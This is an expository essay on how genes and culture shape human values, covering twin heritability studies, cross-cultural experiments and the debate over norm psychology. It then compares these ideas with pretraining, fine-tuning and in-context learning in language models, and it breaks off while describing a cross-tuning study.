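Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, did so for personal values. They sent questionnaires to 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and to their parents. Each item described a person, for instance someone who likes taking risks, and asked how similar the respondent was. Some of the results, in percent of the differences between children, were:

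| Value | Genes | Parents' own rating of the value | Other surroundings twins share | Unshared experience and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 47 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Benevolence | 40 | 1 | 0 | 57 |
| Conformity | 27 | 0 | 11 | 62 |
| Security | 0 | 4 | 11 | 85 |
| Average of all eight values | 26 | 1 | 7 | 65 |

Correcting for the questionnaire's unreliability raises the average genetic share to 37 percent and lowers the share from unshared environment to 50 percent. The zero estimate for security may be due to chance, since the sample had only 138 pairs of identical twins. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, gives a much wider range of statistically significant heritabilities, from 24.5 to 85.7 percent. The low end is probably too high, because the range leaves out estimates that were not significant.

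Differences in political attitudes also seem to have both sources. In a pooled analysis of more than 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies, 40 percent of these differences were associated with genes, 18 percent with shared surroundings and 42 percent with everything else. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) reports these averages and adds an analysis of 2,795 identical and 3,280 fraternal twin pairs from an American study. Based on nine questions about issues such as abortion, divorce and school prayer, it estimates heritability at 43 percent, with an uncertainty range of 34 to 51 percent.

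Schwabe and colleagues also tested whether the effect of surroundings depends on a person's genetic leanings. Unshared experience seemed to matter more for people who leaned genetically towards conservatism, and shared surroundings for those who leaned towards liberalism. When they added up the answers instead of using a statistical model of the questionnaire, the heritability estimate barely changed, at 42 percent, but both interactions reversed direction. The heritability estimate therefore seems more reliable than any account of how genes and surroundings combine.

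### Why parents seem to matter so little

Parents may influence children's values more than the small effect in these studies suggests, because the shared-environment term measures only what makes some families different from others. In the study of schoolchildren, both generations rated benevolence high and power low. The children's averages were about 4.8 and 2.4 on a six-point scale. If nearly every family teaches that kindness matters more than being in charge, the lesson may be very effective and still add nothing to the shared-environment term. Parents can also affect two siblings differently, and the model counts that as unshared experience.

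In other cases, parents' influence is hard to separate from their genes. Authoritarian parents may pass on genes that incline a child towards authoritarianism and also run an authoritarian household. With data on 1,440 German twin families, including 2,016 parents, Kandler and colleagues estimated that this overlap accounted for about 17 percent of the differences in authoritarianism, after correction for measurement error. They also found a direct effect of parents' attitudes. They found neither for social dominance, which families may discuss less often.

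The researchers had expected genetic influence to grow as twins left home and chose their own company. Earlier work on conservatism had found genetic influence only after about age 20. But it did not increase significantly across their three groups of twins, whose average ages were 15, 21 and 27. Surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings did have a growing influence on authoritarianism. This could come from common friends or from twins talking politics with each other, both of which would be horizontal transmission, or learning from peers.

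Cultural transmission can also look genetic. Feldman and Ramachandran (2018), in *Missing compared to what?*, recall a 1973 model by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman in which parents pass on a trait by teaching it, and relatives resemble one another much as they would if the trait were genetic. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes the worst case, in which teaching weakens from parent to child at the same rate as genetic resemblance and no analysis of intact families can separate the two. Data on adopted or fostered children can do so, because these children have one couple's genes and another's upbringing. Cross-tuning, which gives each of two base models the other's fine-tuning data, is a similar design for language models.

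Research on IQ shows how much a heritability estimate can depend on the model. In 1974, Newton Morton's group in Hawaii estimated the heritability of IQ at 0.75, assuming that people choose partners at random. In 1982, with somewhat more data and a model without this assumption, the group got 0.31 for genes and 0.42 for cultural inheritance. Twin estimates for values could be wrong by similar amounts, but it would take a remarkable coincidence for all of them to be wrong that genes have some influence.

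### What heritability measures

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait across a population comes from genetic differences, so it depends on what else varies in that population. A heritability of 40 percent for conservatism does not mean that genes make 40 percent of one person's conservatism. In Stanford News' *Q&A with Stanford's Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*, Feldman compares a trait to the area of a rectangle, which you know little about if you know only one side. A rectangle 3 metres high and 4 metres wide covers 12 square metres, and it makes no sense to ask how many of them come from the height. But if every rectangle in a collection is 4 metres wide, all the differences in area come from height.

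Divorce, for instance, is heritable in twin studies. If a country banned it, the citizens' genes would stay the same, but nobody would divorce, so its heritability there would be undefined because there would be no differences to explain.

*Cultural evolution of genetic heritability* (2022), by Ryutaro Uchiyama, Rachel Spicer and Michael Muthukrishna, argues that cultural change alters heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that genetic differences account for. Culture makes up much of people's environment, so when a practice spreads to everyone, their environments differ less and heritability rises. Heritability falls when a new practice reaches only some people, because their environments then differ more.

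Suppose that attitudes to authority in some country vary for three independent reasons. Genes contribute a variance of 4, cultural differences between communities another 4, and individual experience 2. Then

$$h^2 = \frac{4}{4+4+2} = 0.40$$

Now the whole country adopts one school curriculum and starts watching the same television, and the cultural variance drops to 1. Heritability rises to $4/7$, or about 0.57, though no gene has changed and culture affects people as strongly as before. A second country has the same size, variances and average genetic leanings, but a different curriculum has made its average attitude 6 points more deferential. In a study of both countries together, the gap between them adds a variance of $3^2 = 9$, and heritability falls to $4/16$, or 0.25. A twin study in either country alone would miss this gap, which is now the largest source of difference.

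The calculation keeps the genetic variance fixed, which is not always realistic. A strict society may stop people from acting on their inclinations, which also makes genetic differences less visible. Uchiyama and colleagues call this masking. Whether a more uniform culture raises heritability therefore depends on which variance shrinks proportionally more.

The percentages can mislead even when the causes are fully known. Feldman and Ramachandran describe a simple one-gene model that gives the gene and the parents' example equal weight in producing a trait. Under one set of assumptions about dominance (how much a single copy of the gene, or a single parent with the trait, counts), the environmental share of the variance was about three times the genetic share, but under another set, the genetic share was almost twice the environmental share.

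### Other societies and migrants' children

Culture should be most visible in the differences between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The average offer ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation beyond the family. Whale hunters need a crew and rules for sharing the meat, while Machiguenga families can mostly feed themselves.

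This is a large difference in what people treat as fair, and its link with economic life suggests that they learned their standards of fairness. But the Machiguenga and the Lamalerans also have different ancestors and live in very different places, so the experiment can't rule out other explanations.

Studies of migrants' children help separate the influence of culture from that of place. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli (2009), in *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility*, studied American-born women whose fathers had immigrated. The women lived under American laws and in the American labour market, but their behaviour in 1970 varied with conditions in their fathers' countries of birth in 1950. They had about 0.4 more children (14 percent) when the fertility rate in the father's country had been one standard deviation higher. They worked about 7.5 percent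 more hours a week when women's participation in paid work there had been one standard deviation higher.

These families evidently brought something with them. Customs are the obvious candidate, but the families also brought their genes. Comparing migrants with their own children helps separate the two, since ancestry stays the same while the country of upbringing changes. Alex Mesoudi and colleagues did this in a 2016 study of 286 residents of East London. On measures such as collectivism, British Bangladeshis who had grown up in Britain fell between those who had grown up in Bangladesh and people from non-migrant families.

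Values and customs can change within one population far too quickly for genetic selection to explain, which is further evidence for culture. Feldman told Stanford News that people in early Chinese surveys wanted about three children, even after the government had started to restrict births. About a generation later, most wanted two or fewer, though the wish for a son had changed much more slowly. He also describes Taiwan, where Han Chinese families had avoided marrying into aboriginal communities, whose women didn't bind their feet. Marriage customs changed very quickly after Japan banned foot binding in 1915.

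### A gene for collectivism?

All this supports the view that genes and culture both affect what people value, but it doesn't show that the two coevolved. The best-known attempt to show coevolution for a value is *Culture–gene coevolution of individualism–collectivism and the serotonin transporter gene* (2010), by Joan Chiao and Katherine Blizinsky.

The serotonin transporter gene makes a protein that clears serotonin, a signalling chemical, from the gaps between nerve cells. A stretch of DNA beside the gene comes in a short and a long version. Across 29 nations, Chiao and Blizinsky found a correlation of about 0.70 between how common the short version was and how collectivist the nation was, meaning how far people put the group before the individual. Earlier studies had linked the short version to anxiety and to depression after stressful events. Chiao and Blizinsky proposed that collectivist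 customs protect carriers from stress, so that the customs and the short version each helped the other spread.

Dan Eisenberg and Geoffrey Hayes objected in 2011 that neighbouring nations share both ancestors and customs. Japan and South Korea, for example, are not independent tests of the theory. With 29 independent nations, a correlation of 0.70 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. If shared ancestry left the equivalent of six independent nations, it would arise about once in eight. Many DNA variants that do nothing also differ between East Asia and Europe, and they would correlate with collectivism too. A convincing test has to show that this variant correlates with collectivism more strongly than those variants do. The short version is also rare in sub-Saharan Africa, where many of the societies are collectivist, which is a further problem for the theory.

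The evidence for the biological half of the argument is even weaker. Richard Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 genes often linked to depression, including this one, in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a set, these genes were no more related to depression than randomly chosen genes, and they didn't show the predicted effects in people who had stressful experiences. If the short version of the gene doesn't make people vulnerable to stress, collectivism can't be protecting them from that vulnerability.

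A single gene is unlikely to have a visible effect on a value. Feldman and Ramachandran quote a generalisation from behaviour genetics that a typical behavioural trait involves very many variants, each accounting for a tiny part of the differences between people. When researchers searched the genome for variants linked to conservatism, they found none that met the usual statistical threshold. This result is compatible with a heritability of 40 percent, but it means that nobody can identify the genes a cultural value is supposed to have favoured.

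### What old DNA can say about behaviour

Ancient DNA avoids one weakness of comparing nations, because it lets researchers follow gene variants through time. In a 2024 early version of their study of nearly 16,000 ancient genomes, Ali Akbari and colleagues reported that sets of variants now associated with more schooling, higher household income and better intelligence test scores had become more common in West Eurasia. Variants associated with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder had become rarer.

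This shows that selection probably acted on genes that affect the brain, among other things, but not which behaviour, if any, gave an advantage. Akbari and colleagues caution that they measured these traits in modern industrial societies, and Neolithic Anatolia had no schools. The variants may have spread because of some effect on health or fertility. The scores are also imprecise. One from 2017, based on data from 78,308 people, explained at most 4.8 percent of the differences in intelligence in other samples. Larger studies have since done better, but such scores still tend to lose accuracy in populations unlike the one that supplied the data, and the population of a Bronze Age village was very different from that of modern Britain.

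Coevolution is harder to show for values, because there are no reliable genetic scores for them and skeletons don't reveal what people valued. Researchers would need to show that a norm appeared first in some places, that genetic variants affecting how people respond to it then spread faster there, and that migration doesn't explain the pattern. They could do part of this for milk because fat left in pottery is evidence of where and when people used it.

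Selection on values is easier to look for in the present than in the past. *Political Attitude and Fertility* (Fieder and Huber, 2018) compared political attitudes and numbers of children among 152,380 people from many countries. People at both political extremes, especially the right, had more children on average than people in the middle, but the pattern was inconsistent within individual countries. Even a consistent link would change genes slowly. In the standard formula, the genetic change per generation is heritability times the gap between the average parent, weighted by number of children, and the average person. With a heritability of 0.4 and a gap of 0.05 standard deviations, attitudes would shift by 0.02 standard deviations per generation. A shift of one standard deviation would take 50 generations, or about 1,400 years, if the link between attitude and family size lasted that long.

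### Did people evolve to follow norms?

The capacity to learn and follow norms is a better candidate for coevolution than any one value, because it could have been useful under many different moral codes. In a 2011 paper on norm psychology, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich argued that this capacity evolved genetically because, once communities had shared rules and punished people for breaking them, selection favoured people who readily recognised, remembered and cared about rules.

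Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, agrees that norms were crucial to human cooperation and that people learn their content from others. But she argues that children build the mental skills for handling norms from ordinary learning and reasoning, with help from the people around them, much as they learn to read. She denies that these skills are a genetic adaptation and calls such culturally inherited skills cognitive gadgets.

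Supporters of a genetic norm psychology note that all known societies have norms and that children adopt them early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet handles an object differently from the way an adult just did, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish someone for dividing things unfairly between other people. Adults cooperate even in anonymous games that they will play only once. Heyes answers that different societies could have developed norms separately because they faced similar problems. Early behaviour is evidence of a genetic basis only if children haven't yet had the chance to learn it, and adults constantly reveal what they approve and disapprove of. In the games, the experimenter is always watching. Studies of Western populations outside the laboratory find that people seldom make a sacrifice to punish strangers on someone else's behalf when they think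 nobody is looking.

She also cites evidence that learning norms is much like other learning. Children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who preferred another kind, and some said this preference wasn't allowed. A mechanism for detecting real rules shouldn't so easily mistake common behaviour for required behaviour. In brain scans of adults, finding out that other people agree with their judgement activates the same reward system as food or money.

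People may internalise norms through simple conditioning. For example, a Victorian child stands up when an adult enters the room and gets a smile for it. After many repetitions, doing so comes to feel good in itself, and she stands without expecting a smile. Many animals learn through this kind of conditioning, and it doesn't require a gene like the one in the model of hitchhiking norms.

People's tendency to confuse what is common with what is right seems weaker evidence than Heyes suggests, because an inherited tendency to copy the majority would produce it too. She replies that such a tendency would affect all social learning, not just the learning of norms. That is a good objection to a mechanism specialised for norms, but a more general mechanism could still be genetic. Heyes also gives genes a substantial role in her own theory, arguing that humans evolved better memory and learning,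 a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards. Living among people who enforce norms could well have favoured all of these.

The dispute is therefore partly about how specific the genetic contribution is, and existing experiments don't settle it. Heyes proposes checking whether children's surroundings contain enough information for them to learn each part of norm psychology before that part appears. She offers her account as a framework for such tests and doesn't claim to have proved it, but her criticisms show that the usual evidence for an inherited norm psychology is much weaker than its supporters assumed.

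There is thus good evidence that genes and culture both influence values, although the percentages are uncertain. There is no accepted case in which a particular value and a particular gene shaped each other, and no evidence about values comparable to the evidence on dairying and the ability to digest milk. It is more plausible that a general readiness to learn from others and to care about their approval coevolved with culture, but the argument for this rests largely on mathematical models and on how much more humans depend on social learning than other apes do. If Heyes is right, genetic evolution supplied that readiness and little else, and even the ability to think in terms of rules came from culture.

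## Which part of AI training could play the part of genes?

In people, genes probably supply a readiness to learn from others and to care about their approval, while most particular norms come from culture. This line is harder to draw in a language model. Pretraining might correspond to evolution, or to a childhood spent listening to other people. The genome's counterpart might instead be the program that runs the training, or everything that happens before a user types the first word. Researchers have defended versions of all these comparisons, mostly in essays and interviews about intelligence, but they seldom say what the comparisons would mean for values.

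### Pretraining as evolution

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he gives the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. It has no time to learn this by trial and error, so most of the ability must be inborn. Karpathy doesn't know how to rerun evolution on a computer, but training a network to imitate internet documents also gives it a lot of built-in knowledge and skill. Reinforcement learning can start from there, much as an animal's learning starts from what it is born with.

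His experience suggests why the starting point matters. At OpenAI, he worked on a system meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such systems on top of a pretrained language model, and they work much better.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, makes a similar point with invented numbers in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). A network with random weights might produce a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability $10^{-50}$. After pretraining the probability might be 0.001, and after all the reinforcement learning it might be 0.3. In this example, pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times, and reinforcement learning doubles it about 8 more times.

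Patel objects that evolution gives people a way to acquire knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy grants that the point is subtle and answers that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general machinery for reasoning and picking up new patterns. He suspects that the facts often get in the way, and he would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

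This answer works well for reasoning but less well for values. A model that is tactful about an ugly scarf has learned tact from text about how people treat their friends, so its tact belongs with the knowledge rather than the cognitive core. The core could presumably learn a morality, but it wouldn't already have one. So on Karpathy's account, the part of pretraining that most resembles evolution has the least to do with values.

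Patel's distinction is also too sharp for many animals. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank describes natural selection as storing learned information in the genome. That information can be narrow or general. A nervous system might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it might recognise the features that snakes share. Either way, the animal inherits some content as well as an ability to learn.

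Humans seem to inherit less of this content than most animals do. In Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes an expedition in Australia on which European explorers got into trouble but their escaped camels survived. The camels could smell water from a mile away and detoxify wild plants in their stomachs, and their descendants still live there. People rely on recipes to make dangerous plants safe, and have lost much of the ability to detoxify them in their bodies.

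### The training program as the genome

If genes mainly supply a way of learning, their obvious counterpart is the training code. Byrnes proposed this match in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), using the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the code, a person's lifetime of learning to the training, an adult to the trained player, and evolution to the engineers. For a language model, this would make pretraining and fine-tuning two periods of the same lifetime.

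Scott Alexander reaches a similar view in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He compares next-token prediction with predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. He argues that evolution could not have written a child's native vocabulary or her mother's face into the genome, so it provided learning algorithms instead. AI companies did the same when they gave up trying to write out everything a machine should know.

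The best argument for comparing AI training to learning within a lifetime is that both act more directly on behaviour than evolution does. Byrnes describes two steps in humans. Evolution first produces innate drives such as hunger, then those drives and a person's surroundings shape her desires over her lifetime. Natural selection cannot strengthen a connection in someone's brain because she told the truth once. It can only make genes more common when their carriers tend to have more surviving children. Training adjusts the weights that produced an answer, which makes both pretraining and fine-tuning much more like learning than evolution in this respect.

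In his 2021 essay, Byrnes also argued that people, rather than an automated search, would continue to design the learning algorithms. Automated search is good at producing programs that take little compute to run but are extremely complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, so they suit human designers. He later added that GPT-3, an early large language model, in a sense learns within its layers, and that an automated search had produced this ability. He set the example aside because he doubted that this was the right kind of learning for human-level AI, but it is still an awkward exception to the rule that people design the learning algorithms.

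A more serious difficulty is that the code contains hardly any values. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) compares innate brain structure with the priors of machine learning, and adds that evolution also produced the brain's loss functions, which may be far more complex than the usual ones in AI. The loss in pretraining fits on one line and favours no moral view over another. Human genes are less neutral, since babies dislike pain from the start, regardless of their parents' views about it.

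The reward function in reinforcement learning, the rule that scores a system's actions, is a closer counterpart to innate drives. Byrnes compares it with the parts of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that make food pleasant to a hungry person. But when developers train a language model on human preferences, the score often comes from a reward model, which is usually a pretrained language model itself. Its standards come from culture, so treating it as the counterpart of genes would blur the distinction between genes and culture that the comparison depends on.

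### How much fits in a genome?

Both Patel and Alexander appeal to the small size of the genome. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each one takes two bits:

$$3.1\times10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6.2\times10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 0.78 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

$$70\times10^9 \times 16 \text{ bits} = 1.12\times10^{12} \text{ bits} = 140 \text{ gigabytes}$$

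which is about 180 times as much. (Patel gives the genome three gigabytes, roughly what it would take up as an ordinary text file.) A person inherits two copies, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

The gap between the genome and the brain is larger still. By a common estimate, a human brain has 100 trillion connections. Storing only one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, or about 16,000 genomes' worth of data. Genes therefore cannot specify every connection, and most of the brain's detailed wiring must come from general rules of growth, from chance and from experience.

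The comparison with language models is less solid. Each weight takes up sixteen bits of storage, but that doesn't measure how much learned information it holds. A reader's comment on Buckman's essay *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* suggests that developers use so many weights mainly because this makes training practical, and that the "real" model is probably much smaller. If each weight held two useful bits, the 70-billion-weight model would contain 17.5 gigabytes, still about 23 genomes. But if only a tenth of the genome matters for building a person, the relevant part is under 80 megabytes.

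Developers can also make small models. One version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had about 355 million weights, which at 16 bits each take up 0.71 gigabytes, slightly less than the human genome. Pretraining still gave that model a fair command of English and a stock of facts, so size alone can't explain why pretraining differs from evolution.

What the information describes seems to matter more. A model's weights are the finished network, while a genome is closer to a set of instructions for growing one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls the genome a compressed record of what an organism's ancestors went through, which development unpacks into the brain's initial wiring. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares it to a generative model, a network that can produce, for example, a picture of a horse from a short internal description. Both comparisons suggest that a genome can do more than its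 size implies.

The size argument is weaker than it seems for specific values. The Ten Commandments take up about two kilobytes as plain text, so the genome could hold almost 400,000 copies. But a gene can't refer to a neighbour or to false witness. Before the child has learned these ideas, it would have to pick out the brain cells that will later represent them, and those cells may differ from person to person. Genes can more easily attach a liking or an aversion to something that needs no learning to detect, such as sweetness, pain or the rough outline of a face. This fits Heyes's proposal that people inherit an interest in faces and voices and a sensitivity to social rewards, and build on these to learn their norms.

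A language model doesn't have this problem. It can learn the concept of honesty and a tendency to favour it in the same network from the same text, and fine-tuning can later strengthen a tendency tied to a concept the model already has. The slow process in AI can therefore store much more specific values than the slow process in humans.

A small genome can still set strong biases. A few bits would be enough to record how strongly people tend to copy the majority. But neighbouring villages that share this tendency can end up with opposite customs, so even a very strong bias in how people learn can leave open what they learn. An inborn taste for sugar constrains the outcome more because it is tied to a particular thing.

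Simulations give the reply some support. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), Midler and Pan Vazquez combined simulated natural selection with ordinary training and found that the resulting networks could quickly reach their best performance with fine-tuning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes methods that encode a network's weights in a much smaller artificial genome. One method records only how likely each type of cell is to connect to each other type, and can generate many different networks from those probabilities. This work deals with learning and wiring, not morality. It makes it plausible that a small genome could prepare a brain to learn norms quickly, but the norms would still need another source.

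### Pretraining as cultural learning

A pretraining corpus contains sermons, recipes, court judgments and many arguments between strangers. Nearly all of it counts as culture under Richerson and colleagues' definition, because people acquire such things from one another. In terms of content, pretraining therefore looks far more like growing up in a society than like evolving.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues take a related view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), comparing large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one figure, losing much of the detail, and a language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job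 application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, puts the idea more strongly in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026). He argues that generative AI and much of human culture work by formula, and that formulas are traditions, so generative AI is mechanised tradition.

This makes the model a medium that people learn from, more like a library than a learner. Farrell and colleagues say that individual people create new beliefs and values, and write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They don't think models are agents and would presumably hesitate to say that a model has values. But a medium can have values if a value is only a stable tendency in what it produces. The comparison with a library suits a base model better than one that developers have trained with reinforcement learning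 to carry out long tasks by itself.

Henrich's comments to Patel also suggest that AI can take part in cultural evolution while people supply the motives. He said that AI could greatly expand the collective brain, his term for a population that shares and recombines ideas. He worried that AI systems might copy too accurately, because many human innovations began as copying mistakes. But he described AI as still a tool, and said that humans have the advantage of caring about things.

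Patel mentions an argument by the AI researcher Quintin Pope that also treats training as a way of receiving culture. Humans seem to have had modern brains about 60,000 years ago but took some 50,000 years to accumulate the knowledge that led to farming. AI systems get such knowledge from their training data and don't have to build it up again. Karpathy agreed only in part, saying in 2025 that language models had no culture of their own because they weren't writing books for one another.

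If pretraining is cultural learning, the theory of conformity helps to show what kind. Suppose the corpus describes many greetings between strangers, of which 60 percent are handshakes and 40 percent are bows, and nothing else in the text shows which is coming. If the model gives a handshake the probability $p$, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when $p = 0.6$. A model that exaggerated the majority by giving handshakes a probability of 0.8 would have a loss of 0.778. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to reproduce each custom as often as it appears, which theorists call unbiased copying.

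Developers can add conformity later, when the model generates text, by lowering a setting called temperature. This makes the model favour its likeliest continuations more strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, so handshakes go from 60 to 69 percent. Farrell and colleagues see a risk of uniformity even without this, because models are more accurate about situations that are common in their data than about rare ones.

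People imitate much more selectively than models do in pretraining. Byrnes points out that someone becomes more likely to try skateboarding after seeing a person she admires take it up, but less likely if she despises the skateboarder. He argues that people imitate because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from the brain's reward signals. A brain also distinguishes between seeing an action and doing it, while pretraining does not. If the next letter in the text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" there, without needing a motive.

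The best objection to treating pretraining as cultural learning is that pretraining has no preference for successful or respected authors, while biases in whom people copy are central to the theory. The loss gives a sentence the same weight whoever wrote it. Developers add some selectiveness when they filter the corpus and more when they fine-tune, but in both cases they, rather than the model, choose whom to copy.

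Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denies that imitation is a basic form of learning, even in people. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown how. In his view, animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trial and error, and school is a late exception. Patel replied with Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which involves so many steps that nobody could work them out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such learning a small thing on top of what humans share with other animals.

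Sutton may be right about how much of human intelligence this layer accounts for, but it matters far more for values, because it contains nearly everything on which moral codes differ. A squirrel can learn a lot about the world without learning that it is wrong to eat pork. Sutton's emphasis on reward fits one account of how people internalize norms. Heyes suggests that a Victorian child comes to like standing up for adults because they smile at her. If so, the nearest thing in AI is reinforcement learning from people's approval. Pretraining would correspond to the child's knowledge of what people around her do and say, and fine-tuning would correspond to the adults' smiles.

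Sutton also denies that imitation gives a model a useful prior. He argues that a prior is a first guess about the truth, and that predicting text involves no goal that could make one answer right and another wrong. But developers can add a goal afterwards, and the prior then proves useful. Karpathy's web-page system had a goal but no such prior, and it made no progress.

### The prompt as a lifetime

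Another proposal treats all of training as evolution and a conversation as the model's lifetime. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. If a prompt lists several surnames spelled backwards, the model will usually reverse the next one too, without any change to its weights. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel compared this with human learning. Training produces the ability to learn in context, as evolution produced the ability to learn during a lifetime, and in both cases the resulting ability seems to work differently from the process that created it.

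The first half of this proposal has other defenders. Buckman states it in his title, and *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) had already suggested that training a network from random weights may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. In *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (2026), the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro describe training as very fast evolution in an environment made only of text. They discuss the poverty of the stimulus, the old argument that children hear too little speech to work out a grammar without inborn help. This shortage certainly doesn't apply to language models. If a child hears 100 million words by her early teens, a generous figure, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 amount to more than 100,000 childhoods. A lineage might learn from that much experience, though no individual does.

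Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, also draws on evolutionary biology. Adapting Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, she told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights. Researchers can follow her advice to explain a network by its history without deciding what corresponds to genes.

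However, in-context learning may be somewhat similar to training. Karpathy described experiments in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line and had it predict the next value. The network found the line, and its internal calculations resembled gradient descent. But Patel estimates that a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 keeps about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of pretraining, while each token in a prompt adds about 320 kilobytes to the model's temporary store, or about 35 million times as much. Karpathy therefore compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory.

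A model's context window is a poor match for a person's lifetime of experience. A person's experiences change her brain for good, but a model keeps nothing from a conversation unless someone saves it and puts it into a later prompt or further training. A user who asks for blunt answers will get them only while the request is in the context window. If a value is a tendency that holds across many prompts, no single prompt can give a model one. Treating all of training as genes and the context window as a lifetime would make every value a model has inborn, which is close to the opposite of the human case.

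Parham Pourdavood, Michael Jacob and Terrence Deacon draw the genetic analogy differently in *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics* (2025), comparing the whole trained model to DNA and human culture to the living thing. DNA preserves useful patterns without containing the living processes that use them. Similarly, a language model preserves patterns of human expression that mean something only when people interpret them again. The comparison is about what models could do for a culture and doesn't explain how a model comes to favour honesty.

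For values, pretraining seems to match cultural learning most closely, because it passes on a record of what people have praised and condemned, which the human genome does not contain. Pretraining resembles evolution in coming first, but not in what it passes on. If pretraining is culture, however, hardly anything is left to play the part of genes. The architecture and the loss favour no particular morality, and a network with random weights has nothing comparable to the hunger, pain and liking for company that human learners start with.

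Pretraining can still be the slow process and fine-tuning the fast one, even if neither corresponds to genes. Henrich told Patel that in models of cultural evolution, the best place to store information depends on how fast the world changes. Genes are best when it changes slowly, culture when it changes at a moderate pace, and individual learning when it changes so fast that the previous generation knows nothing useful. Developers face a similar choice. What "please" means can go into pretraining, a company's policy on medical advice into fine-tuning, and one user's dislike of long answers into the prompt.

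| Match | In the place of genes | In the place of later learning | Who proposes it | Main difficulty for values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as evolution | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Karpathy | The corpus consists of culture |
| Training program as genome | Architecture, learning rule and settings | All training of the weights | Byrnes, Alexander | The program favours no moral view |
| Pretraining as cultural learning | Almost nothing | Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Farrell and colleagues come close | The model doesn't choose whom to copy |
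| Prompt as lifetime | All training of the weights | In-context learning | Patel; for the first half, Buckman and van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro | What a model learns in a prompt doesn't last |
| Model as DNA for culture | The trained model | People's reinterpretation of its output | Pourdavood and colleagues | It doesn't explain how the model gets values |

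## How much of a model's values comes from pretraining?

If pretraining matters more than fine-tuning, models built on the same base model should stay alike even when developers tune them on different data. Different base models should instead become more alike after the same tuning if fine-tuning matters more. Most finished models differ in both stages, so researchers use experiments to separate the two effects. Some have swapped the tuning data between base models, and others have pretrained copies of one network on different text.

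### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated where models get their cognitive biases, such as rating a treatment higher when told that 90 percent of patients survive than when told that 10 percent die. They introduced cross-tuning, which swaps the fine-tuning datasets between models. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with about 7 and 11 billion weights. OLMo's developers had originally tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. T5's developers had used Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language tasks into instructions with answers.

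Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset three times, using a different random seed each time. The seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. This produced 12 models, which they tested for 32 biases.

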